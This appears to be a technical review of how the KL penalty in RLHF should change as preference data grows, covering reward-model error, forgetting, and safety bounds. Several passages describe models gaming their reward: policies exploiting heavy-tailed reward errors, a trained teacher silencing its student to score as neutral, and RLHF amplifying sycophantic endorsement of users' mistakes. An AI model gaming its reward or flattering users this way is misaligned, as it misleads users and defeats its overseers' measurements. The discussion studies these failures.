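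A small model with invented numbers shows what systematic error does to the KL budget. Take Gao and colleagues' best-of-N formula, d(a − b d) with d = √K, set a to 1, and split b into a systematic part s and a part that shrinks with the number of comparisons:

true gain = d − (s + 10/√n) d²

The gain peaks at d = 1/(2(s + 10/√n)). If the reward model's own score rises in proportion to d, as it does for normally distributed rewards, and the units make that score equal to d, then the β that stops training at the peak is 1/(2d). This comes to

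β = s + 10/√n

| Comparisons | Best K, s = 0 | Best β, s = 0 | Best K, s = 0.05 | Best β, s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 25 | 0.10 | 11 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 250 | 0.032 | 38 | 0.082 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,500 | 0.010 | 69 | 0.060 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 100 | 0.050 |

Without systematic error, β falls toward zero in proportion to 1/√n. With a systematic error of s = 0.05, β falls by 60% between 10,000 and a million comparisons, and further data can justify lowering it by at most another 17%. The budget never exceeds 100 nats. The two parts of the error are equal at 40,000 comparisons, and the systematic part is larger after that.

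Overlooking s does much more harm than being too cautious. Suppose a developer with a million comparisons assumes that s is zero when it is really 0.05. Training to 2,500 nats then gives a gain of −100, far worse than the starting model. The best achievable gain is 4.2, and a developer who never raised the budget above 25 nats would still get 3.5.

Nobody knows s for a real reward model, and real errors need not split so neatly. But the levelling off occurs whatever the particular numbers are, as long as some of the harm from moving further does not shrink with n.

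### How strong a pull an imperfect reward needs

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a similar floor from a single measurable-sounding quantity, the correlation r between the reward model's scores and the true reward over the reference model's answers. (The letter r stands for this correlation in the rest of this subsection.) Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over those answers. The reward model's score is then

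score = r · (true reward) + √(1 − r²) · W

where W is whatever else the score responds to. W also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it is uncorrelated with the true reward. When the policy moves away from the reference model, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits how much the average of W can rise. The limit is √(C(π) − 1), where C(π) is the coverage coefficient from the section on scarce data. Rearranging gives

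true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ gain in score − √(1 − r²) · √(C(π) − 1) ]

If training makes the bracket positive, the true reward has certainly improved. The natural objective is therefore the score minus a penalty of σ√(1 − r²) · √(C(π) − 1), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward model's scores before rescaling. The coefficient σ√(1 − r²) is 0.60σ when the correlation r is 0.8, 0.44σ when it is 0.9 and 0.14σ when it is 0.99.

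More comparisons reduce the coefficient only if they raise r, the correlation between the score and the true reward. Suppose the score equals the true reward plus independent noise whose variance is 1,000/n times that of the true reward. The coefficient then falls from 0.71σ at 1,000 comparisons to 0.10σ at 100,000, roughly in proportion to 1/√n. If the score also includes a rater bias with a quarter of the true reward's variance, unrelated to both the true reward and the noise, the coefficient falls from 0.75σ at 1,000 comparisons to 0.45σ at 100,000 and levels off there, because r cannot exceed 0.89.

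In practice, a developer can't compute r without knowing the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues could compute it in their RLHF experiment because a gold model again supplied the true reward. Training without a pull lowered the true reward from the starting policy's 16.37 to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The pull prevented a large loss but allowed only a modest gain. The experiment did not vary the number of comparisons.

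### What a shared bias does as comparisons accumulate

Researchers have analysed flattery more closely than any other bias in this setting. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study models that endorse a user's mistaken belief instead of correcting it. They assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that fits them as well as possible, which removes estimation error, but endorsement can still increase. Under a strong pull, it increases whenever the reward model scores endorsing answers higher on average than correcting ones. A reward model that matches the raters' choices exactly will score them this way if the raters tend to favour endorsing answers.

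In an illustrative case, the reference model endorses a mistaken belief 30% of the time, and raters choose the endorsement over the correction in 60% of comparisons. The reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The trained policy then endorses the mistake 39% of the time at β = 1, 49% at β = 0.5, and 96% at β = 0.1.

More comparisons of this kind only measure the raters' preference more precisely. If a developer sets β to 1 at 100 comparisons and then follows the 1/√n rule, β falls to 0.1 by 10,000 comparisons. The policy's rate of endorsement rises from 39% to 96%, even though the raters' mild preference hasn't changed.

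Weakening the pull can even make training increase flattery where it previously reduced it. Shapira and colleagues note that as the pull weakens, the highest-scoring answers matter more and the average score matters less. Suppose the reward model gives every correcting answer a score of 1, while 99% of endorsing answers score 0 and the other 1%, which are unusually charming, score 3. Correcting answers then score much higher on average. If the reference model endorses and corrects equally often, the trained policy endorses 30% of the time at β = 1 and 97% of the time at β = 0.25. A developer who tested the policy at β = 1 would have concluded that feedback was reducing flattery.

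The researchers tested how often real reward models score answers that endorse a mistaken belief above answers that correct it. They added a mistaken belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. They then generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. In best-of-N sampling, choosing from more answers, which weakens the pull, increased endorsement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. Weakening the pull therefore helped on most prompts but did harm on a large minority.

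Some of that tilt may not come from raters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses a grader that accounts for whether the user was right to examine three public collections of comparisons. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Human feedback is therefore unlikely to encourage flattery in general. A reward model could still overgeneralise from cases where agreeing was correct, and more comparisons in which the user is wrong would help prevent that.

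### Measurements on growing datasets

Few experiments track a particular bias as the amount of feedback grows. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported the largest in *WorldPM*. They trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. In each pair, the answer with more net votes counted as preferred. They then measured how strongly the models' predictions correlated with which answer was longer.

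Early in training, the models relied heavily on length. They correctly judged 82% of the pairs in which people had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which people had preferred the shorter one. They relied on length less as the data grew. Accuracy on the first group held steady, while accuracy on the second rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pairs.

The correlation between length and the models' predictions fell toward the correlation in the votes themselves, which was positive, but stayed above it throughout. More data was therefore removing the models' excessive reliance on length as an easy cue, but more votes from the same site would only reinforce the preference for length in the votes. Some of that preference is legitimate, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives an idea of how large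 the models' over-reliance on such cues can be. In its tests of length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, reward models conflicted with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of evaluations.

Wang and colleagues also tracked the models' errors on test data from other sources. On tests with planted flaws, such as factual errors or answers to the wrong question, the loss fell as a power of the amount of training data at every model size. This supports weakening the pull, since a policy might otherwise exploit such flaws. On tests of subjective preference, the loss soon stopped falling and in some cases rose, whether the labels came from chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4.

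The researchers then had the reward models choose the best of 256 answers. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, results on AlpacaEval, whose GPT-4 judge tends to favour longer answers, peaked after 600,000 pairs. Results on Arena Hard, whose judge is instructed to value concision, kept improving until 10 million. More feedback made the reward model better at predicting what StackExchange users value, but beyond 600,000 pairs this improved results only on Arena Hard.

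Reward models inherit some biases from the pretrained models they start from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports consistent differences in values between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, two families of open models. The differences proved durable in experiments that trained reward models from different starting points on identical data, varying the source and amount of that data. Enough data that bear on this kind of bias should eventually correct it, but comparisons about other matters leave it unchanged. It is also hard for the pull to guard against this bias, because the policy and the reward model may come from the same pretrained model.

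### Rare, enormous errors

A stronger pull gives no protection against certain errors, unlike in the cases discussed so far. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the reward model's score as the true reward plus an error, and shows that the outcome depends on how likely very large errors are.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose that under the reference model the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. A policy could leave 99% of its behaviour unchanged and use the other 1% for answers with errors above 1,000, which the reference model gives one time in a billion. Its average score would rise by about 15, with a KL divergence from the reference model of 0.15 nats. If it instead gave one answer in 100,000 with an error above a million, the average score would again rise by about 15,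 but the divergence would be only 0.0003 nats. For a normally distributed score, that much divergence could raise the average by at most 0.024 standard deviations.

If the reward errors are heavy-tailed, then for any β, however large, some policies get arbitrarily high penalised scores with divergence arbitrarily close to zero, yet their true reward is no better than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A fixed KL budget fails in the same way. Collecting more comparisons helps only if it removes the extreme errors, because even dividing every error by a thousand leaves the tail heavy. Capping the reward prevents the problem at any sample size.

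The advice is the opposite when the tails are light. If the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the policy's average true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. Weakening the pull then helps, even with a poor reward model fitted to few comparisons. Gao and colleagues' proof for normally distributed errors, described earlier, is a special case.

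Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies. The larger model's scores on 16,000 answers from a chat model looked approximately normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores on random strings of tokens. The larger model's scores on random strings were harder to interpret. They also searched for strings with exceptionally high scores. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13 nats and raise its average score by less than 0.03, so the search did not find a way to gain much reward with little divergence. But it covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

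Light-tailed errors alone don't make it safe to drop the pull. Kwa and colleagues attribute the falls that Gao and colleagues measured to errors that depend on the true reward. In their example, the true reward is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Answers within one standard deviation of average have normally distributed errors with a variance of 4, and all others have no error. The errors average zero at every level of quality, yet selecting for ever higher scores ends up choosing mediocre answers with large positive errors. If more data reduced the standard deviation of those errors from 2 to below 1, the same selection would end up choosing excellent answers. But more data wouldn't shrink errors that came from a habit of the raters, so selection would go on failing.

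### Closeness to an imitation

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the pull fails as a safety measure in novel situations. People often think of it as a safety measure because they expect a policy close to a model that imitates human writers to behave much as a person would.

One problem is that KL divergence, unlike ordinary distance, depends on direction. Suppose a trusted person never takes some harmful action, and an imitation of that person takes it 0.5% of the time. The person's divergence from the imitation is only 0.005 nats. A policy identical to the imitation has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person.

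Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves and halves a hypothesis's prior weight for each additional bit in its program. Every hypothesis in its collection has a twin that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and from then on pursues reward. If describing the event and the pursuit of reward takes 20 more bits, the twin begins with at least 2⁻²⁰ of the original's weight. The two have made identical predictions so far, so no past data can change that ratio. When the event occurs, a policy can switch to pursuing reward, and the switch adds at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats, to its total divergence from the imitator, however long it continues.

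This bound doesn't depend on the number of human comparisons. It does depend on the amount of imitation data, but only because more data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The KL budget that would keep such a policy safe therefore barely increases as the imitator learns more.

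No real model is an ideal imitator of this kind, so an experiment tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral played both a teacher and a student in conversation, and the teacher was trained to make the student's replies sound as positive as possible. The budget was 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens, and the lower figure falls within the 9 to 14 nats of the logarithmic rule in the previous section. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. A silent student counted as neutral, which was a safe score, and after the first few empty turns the imitator assigned high probability to more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same with moderate success.

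GPT-3.5 judged the 20-nat teacher better than the untrained one in only 11% of comparisons, and the 10-nat teacher in 15%. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were at least as frequent, even though the divergence per token was lower. A budget that looks tiny per token can therefore still allow a permanent change of behaviour. The reward here was crude, and a good reward model would presumably have penalised empty replies, but the experiment shows that a moderate budget does little to restrain a policy when the reward is wrong.

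Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model as a remedy. It keeps every hypothesis about the person that is still reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. If one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the cautious model gives them 0.7 and 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks a person for help. With high probability, a policy's divergence from this model is at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a KL budget measured against the model also limits divergence from the person, as developers intend.

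Under this scheme, more data give the policy more freedom without any change in β or K, because the cautious model triggers fewer requests for help as the data rule out hypotheses. Nobody yet knows how to build such a model at practical scale, and staying close to human behaviour would also limit how far the policy could surpass it.

### How much feedback a safe objective would need

One might still hope that enough feedback would make the reward safe to pursue without any pull. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, estimate how much that would take for an agent that acts in the world and whose fixed objective scores only outcomes. They define a catastrophe as doing much worse than an agent that knows nothing, which is usually harmless because it is incompetent. Their theorem gives a minimum for the information about people's preferences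 that the objective must contain if a fully capable agent is to avoid catastrophe:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) · D

For each outcome, a capable agent has some chance of being able to bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face, and p is the highest of these averages. D grows with the number of bits needed to specify one safe outcome. The 1/p appears because many safe outcomes turn out to be unreachable, so the objective has to rank a great many alternatives correctly.

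Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 on a scale where perfect is 1, and an agent pursuing an unrelated objective scores about 0.001. D is then about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits. A comparison on which people split 70 to 30 carries at most 0.12 bits, provided nobody chose the pair with the answer in mind, so 4 million bits would take at least 33 million comparisons. If p is one in a billion, the minimum rises to 33 billion. For an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues think that D alone could be terabytes and 1/p could be millions or billions.

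The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but the paper argues that the requirement can remain just as large. Real preferences have much more structure than either version allows, so the numbers are better read as a warning than as an estimate. Chat, where people read and judge answers one at a time, is also a less risky setting than one where an agent can rearrange its surroundings.

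More feedback therefore brings a safe objective closer, but reaching one may take so much feedback that ordinary growth in the dataset makes no practical difference. Until then, restraint is valuable. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, for any positive amount of information there is an objective and a strength of KL penalty at which the agent does better than one that knows nothing. They call this Goldilocks' law. It shows that a useful strength exists, but not how that strength should change as feedback accumulates.

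### Better feedback instead of more

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not remove systematic error, but developers can reduce it by collecting a different kind. In the illustrative model, starting from 100,000 comparisons with a bias of s = 0.05, halving the bias supports a budget of 78 nats, while collecting ten times as much data supports only 69. At 10,000 comparisons, halving the bias helps about as much as doubling the data, so the number of comparisons still matters while data are scarce.

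The source of the labels can make a large difference even when their number stays the same. Wang and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, each on 800,000 pairs from a different website. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the StackExchange version scored 84.4, the Reddit version 77.0 and the Quora version 69.0.

Several changes to how people give feedback target particular biases. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models favor flattery more when raters write their own prompts, because a rater with a mistaken belief will prefer answers that confirm it. If so, having someone else rate the answers would help. Assistance, such as a debate between two models arguing opposite sides of a question, might also let raters judge claims they couldn't check alone. Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's answers addresses poor coverage. Marklund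 and colleagues expect an agent to do better if people keep correcting its objective as they watch it act, and if it can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Their theorem does not apply to an objective that changes this way, but they have not shown that changing it avoids catastrophe.

Developers can also correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to training that stops endorsement of mistakes from rising above the reference model's level, which is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for answers that endorse a mistake. This leaves the pull on all other behavior unchanged, but it requires a reliable way to detect those answers. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes reward models that score answers on a written list of qualities and learn from comparisons how much weight to give each quality. One such model learned to reward flattery even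 though its labels came from another AI whose instructions discouraged flattery. Developers can prevent this, whatever the labels contain, by requiring the weights on undesirable qualities to be zero or negative.

Such corrections work only for biases that someone has noticed, and they can have side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that penalising length can push training toward flattery or expressions of confidence, which tend to accompany length in the responses raters prefer. In one study it cites, two methods of removing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. A developer who has corrected one bias therefore has reason to measure the others before lowering β.

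## Does keeping the model's other abilities require a constant pull?

A developer who collects comparisons of chat answers usually wants the trained model to stay as good at translation, programming and arithmetic, which the comparisons don't cover. Collecting ten times as many would make the reward model a better judge of chat but would add no information about translation. Ivison and colleagues saw maths scores fall at low β, which may be an example of training damaging an ability that the comparisons don't cover.

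Keeping old abilities requires lasting protection for the prompts or parameters those abilities depend on. β controls these only indirectly, because the usual penalty measures divergence on the prompts used in training, and forgetting happens on other prompts. The need for lasting protection therefore doesn't by itself imply that β should stay constant as feedback accumulates.

### How training on chat can damage translation

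Forgetting happens because all prompts share the same parameters. The exact solution from the first section, π_ref exp(r/β)/Z, applies to each prompt separately. If a model stored a separate distribution for every prompt, training it on chat would not change its translations.

Suppose a model has two parameters, u and v, which both start at zero. Its behaviour on chat prompts depends on the sum u + v, and its behaviour on translation prompts depends on v alone. Translation is best at v = 0, and the model best fits the comparisons of chat answers when u + v = 1. Ordinary gradient training changes both parameters equally and ends with each at 0.5, which damages translation. Setting u to 1 and leaving v at 0 would fit the comparisons equally well without damaging translation. More chat comparisons determine the sum more precisely, but not how it should be split between u and v.

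A KL penalty on the chat prompts also depends only on the sum. If the penalty is strong enough to stop the sum at 0.5, v stops at 0.25. This halves the damage because the model learns half as much.

### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) examined how well divergence on the training prompts predicts forgetting. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen language model separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

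Across dozens of training settings, the reinforcement learning runs with the best trade-offs improved accuracy on the new task while the old scores hardly changed. With supervised fine-tuning, even the best trade-offs involved substantial losses elsewhere, most sharply in mathematics. The reinforcement learning runs used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty (β = 0), so a model can learn a new task with little forgetting without that penalty.

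To find out why, the researchers built a network small enough to train to completion many times. It learned to classify pictures of clothing and to recognise whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, with any digit of the right parity counted as correct. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at clothing. The drop in clothing performance followed the same curve for both training methods when plotted against the network's divergence from its starting point on the digits. A quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.71 for the same kind of fit to the language models' results. Measures of how far the small network's parameters had moved predicted the drop much less well, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58.

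If divergence is what matters, then supervised fine-tuning on the right labels should cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated, for every image, the label probabilities closest to the starting network's own that gave no weight to wrong labels. If the network gives an image of a 4 the labels 2, 4 and 7 with probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, the closest correct labelling is 2 with probability 0.75 and 4 with probability 0.25. Supervised training on these "oracle" labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another test, a network trained to imitate a reinforcement-trained one reached about the same trade-off as its teacher, so the network's final behaviour mattered more than the algorithm used to train it.

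With pass-or-fail rewards, the oracle is also the limit of the KL-penalised policy as β goes to zero, and it is often close to the starting model. For example, a model that succeeds on 20% of its attempts can reach perfect success at a KL divergence of log 5, or about 1.6 nats, from where it started. The low forgetting at β = 0 may not carry over to RLHF, because reward models give graded scores with few ties.

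Shenfeld and colleagues also measured KL(π₀‖π), where π₀ is the starting model, which reverses the direction of the usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref). Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often and training cuts the second to one time in a thousand. The usual divergence is then 0.69 nats and can never exceed log 2 (also about 0.69), while the reversed divergence is 2.8 nats and grows without limit as the second answer disappears. Capping the usual divergence therefore doesn't cap the one in the forgetting curve. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) notes the same mismatch: the theory behind RL's Razor uses the usual direction, while the measurements use the reverse. In the small network, the usual direction predicted forgetting almost as well (R² of 0.93), so the difference may matter mainly when a policy abandons some answers altogether.

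If forgetting depended only on divergence, keeping forgetting constant would require fixing the KL budget K rather than β. Raising K from 9 to 14 nats, as the logarithmic rule suggests, would then increase forgetting, even if there were strong evidence for allowing the extra divergence.

### Where the relation breaks down

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a looser relation. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle, then tested each model on the other two tasks, mathematics and safety. Models trained with reinforcement learning again forgot much less. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned the puzzle by imitating a larger model, it gained 25.5 points on the puzzle and lost an average of 36.4 on the other tests. With reinforcement learning, it gained 60.4 points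 and lost nothing on the other tests.

The researchers also tested the penalty directly by running reinforcement learning with it (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0). The trade-off between learning and forgetting was about the same, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. The researchers attribute the low forgetting to on-policy data, meaning answers the current model wrote.

Across two of their smaller models and all methods and tasks, the correlation between KL(π₀‖π) and forgetting was 0.52. In some cases, though, a larger divergence came with less forgetting. When the 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on general knowledge, imitating its own correct answers gave a divergence of 39 and a loss of 35 points, while imitating a larger model gave a divergence of 48 and a loss of 29 points. Reinforcement learning on the puzzle gave the same model a divergence of 71 and no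 loss. Some of this irregularity may be measurement error, because each estimate came from only 100 examples and divergences are hard to compare between tasks with answers of different lengths.

Later tests are also mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) examined two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On one dataset, larger divergence was associated with more forgetting of both mathematics and instruction following. On a biomedical dataset, it was often associated with less forgetting of instruction following. Each correlation was based on six runs, too few to settle much. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), which trains a similar Qwen model on science questions, tests several old abilities because forgetting can affect some and not others, which an average over benchmarks can hide.

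The two-parameter example shows how divergence on the training prompts can predict forgetting well in one set of experiments and badly in another. If every run changes u and v equally, the damage to translation is always half the change in chat, so the change in chat predicts the damage exactly. A method that changed only v would do twice as much damage for the same change in chat.

### Penalising divergence on the wrong prompts

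In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) dispute the claim that reinforcement learning naturally resists forgetting. They point out that some earlier tests used datasets two to seven years older than the model, which the model might have seen in pretraining. They trained models that handle both images and text on five recent tasks in succession, from medical questions to financial charts. The table shows a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy, measured just after it learned each task and again after the whole sequence.

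| Training method | Just after learning (%) | After all five tasks (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 2.4 |

GRPO and GSPO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms, and CPO is the researchers' own method. Models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, but they still forgot a good deal. At this model size, the ordinary KL penalty reduced forgetting somewhat. Across three sizes, however, it consistently reduced how much the models learned and did not consistently improve their final accuracy.

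Luo and colleagues trace the problem to where developers measure the penalty. They prove that if D is the divergence KL(π_old‖π) per answer on an old task's prompts, then the average reward on that task changes by at most

B √(D/2)

where B is the range of the reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats can cost at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the bound equals the entire range and guarantees nothing. Divergence on the new task's prompts gives no such guarantee unless the new and old prompts are sufficiently alike. So a budget of 9 nats on chat prompts, whether or not it suits the reward model, doesn't limit the damage to translation.

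### How forgetting grows with the amount of training

Some studies of supervised fine-tuning have measured forgetting as training continues or as the dataset grows. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024) varied the number of training steps and of trainable parameters. Forgetting increased almost linearly as the loss on the new data fell. Stopping early or training fewer parameters did not avoid forgetting at a given level of performance on the new task.

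*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) uses a model's size and the number of fine-tuning tokens to predict its loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning. It fits a separate formula for each domain of text, so a rule that set the protection against forgetting from the amount of data alone would not account for the domain.

These results come from imitation, and the reinforcement learning experiments above did not vary the amount of feedback. To find out how forgetting depends on n in RLHF, someone would have to train policies on human datasets of different sizes, match the policies' divergence from the pretrained model, and test the abilities that the comparisons don't cover.

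### A prior worth a trillion tokens

There is a Bayesian argument for a pull that hardly ever fades, and it puts the prior on the model's parameters instead of its answers. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, consider a network that learns task A and then task B. If the two datasets are independent given the parameters θ, Bayes' rule gives

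log P(θ | A, B) = log P(B | θ) + log P(θ | A) + constant

Everything the network learned from A enters through P(θ | A), which serves as the prior for B. Calculating this distribution exactly is infeasible, so the researchers approximate it by a bell curve around θ_A, the parameters after task A. Training on B then minimises

loss on B + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ_A,ᵢ)²

The method is called elastic weight consolidation because its penalty acts like a spring on each parameter. The spring's stiffness, Fᵢ, is the parameter's Fisher information, which measures how much the network's predictions on A change when the parameter changes. A parameter with no effect on those predictions has zero stiffness and can move freely.

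For a language model, A is pretraining and B is the human feedback. Suppose pretraining used a trillion tokens and a developer has 100,000 comparisons, each carrying as much information about some parameter as 1,000 tokens. Together the comparisons are worth 10⁸ tokens against pretraining's 10¹², so they should move that parameter only 0.01% of the way from its pretrained value to the value that best fits them. With a million comparisons, the figure is 0.1%. The prior's weight per comparison still falls as 1/n, as any prior's does, but it starts so high that the pull on this parameter is practically constant.

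In the two-parameter model, accumulating chat comparisons removes almost all of the prior's influence on u + v, which the comparisons measure, but the prior still determines how that sum divides between u and v. Suppose the prior on v, the parameter that translation depends on, counts as much as 100 comparisons, and the prior on u counts as much as one. After 100 comparisons, the best estimate has u + v at 0.990 and v at 0.0098. After 10,000 comparisons, u + v is 0.9999 and v is 0.0099.

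A penalty of equal strength on both parameters can't do this. If it held v at 0.01, it would also hold u at 0.01, and the model would make only 2% of the change that people want. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same problem when they trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently. With an equal penalty on all parameters, the network retained much of the first task but couldn't learn the second properly. With penalties of different strengths, it retained the first and learned the second. In a test on ten Atari games, ordinary training never produced an agent that could play more than one, while elastic weight consolidation produced an agent that could play several.

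Taken literally, though, the argument would preserve too much. Pretraining text is evidence about what people write, and developers use feedback because what people write differs from what users want. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote more requests for stories. A prior weighted as a trillion tokens of evidence would protect that habit along with the model's French. Someone has to decide which pretrained behaviour is worth keeping. In elastic weight consolidation, part of that decision is the choice of λ, which sets the importance of the old task relative to the new one. For the Atari games, the researchers chose λ by trial, so the strength of the pull did not come from Bayes' rule here either.

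It is also hard to estimate how strongly each parameter should be held in place. In Shenfeld and colleagues' small network, parameter change weighted by Fisher information predicted forgetting with an R² of only 0.58. Luo and colleagues' CPO uses a substitute that takes less computation, protecting the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen parameters instead reduced final accuracy from 67.3% to 56.2%, barely better than GSPO. Replacing CPO's penalty on the absolute size of each change with a squared one, closer to Kirkpatrick and colleagues' penalty, gave 57.4%. Luo and colleagues explain that a squared penalty permits small changes in many protected parameters, which add up.

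For small changes, the full version of the spring penalty is approximately KL(π_old‖π) on the old task's prompts, so a pull that differs by parameter and a KL penalty on old prompts are two ways of doing the same thing. The Bayesian argument supports either one, but not a constant β on the feedback prompts, where people have said what they want changed.

### Other ways to keep old abilities

OpenAI's InstructGPT project ran into this problem early. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that RLHF made GPT-3 worse at several public language tests, a cost the researchers called an alignment tax. They added a second term to the training objective:

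E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) + γ E[log π(x)]

where x is text from the pretraining data and γ sets how much that text counts. The extra term reduced the losses on all the tests, although the model still lagged behind GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. The researchers also tried raising β instead. This cut the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on the two reading tests, whether the reference was the fine-tuned model or the original GPT-3. With a suitable γ, they could reverse the losses on both tests at little cost in reward.

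Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, show that developers can preserve a model's other abilities without its original pretraining data. A frozen copy of the model can generate similar text, and a penalty on KL(π_ref‖π) over that text keeps the trained model's predictions close to the frozen copy's. They taught a 1-billion-parameter Llama chat model to write code in Verilog, a language for designing hardware, from about 200,000 examples. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its scores on science and general knowledge, and the penalty prevented almost all of that drop. The penalty worked equally well on self-generated text and on another model's pretraining data. Training the model to predict the other model's data without the penalty made forgetting worse, perhaps because it also had to learn a new distribution.

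The protection depends on the model having spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained a 6-million-parameter model on 17,000 tokens per parameter, until it had little capacity left. It could then improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, however they set the penalty. A similar model trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning and mostly very small models, so they are better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how large its effect is in RLHF.

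Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, used it for RLHF on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, with a reward model trained on human judgements of 10,000 instructions. Removing the KL penalty did not lower the policy's win rate, which was 48.2% without it and 47.5% with it. They also asked the models for short biographies and checked the facts. Before RLHF, 39.7% of the stated facts were correct. After RLHF, the figure was 39.4% for the LoRA model with a KL penalty, 38.4% for the LoRA model without one, and 34.5% for a published model with all its parameters trained.

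Low-rank training may therefore have replaced most of the penalty's protection in that case. But Sun and colleagues lacked the resources to train all the parameters without a penalty for comparison, and the published model's biographies were much longer, which may have lowered its accuracy. In an experiment on mathematical text, Marek and colleagues found that LoRA learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more. Training few parameters therefore doesn't ensure that the model's other abilities are unaffected.

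On-policy training seems more dependable. Chen and colleagues got most of its benefit from supervised fine-tuning when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data, but not when the initial model wrote all the answers once. Ordinary RLHF is on-policy, but DPO on a fixed dataset is not. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, models trained with SimPO, which uses fixed pairs of good and bad answers, lost about as much of their other abilities as models trained with supervised fine-tuning. SimPO has no reference model, so this result doesn't show how much DPO's β would help.

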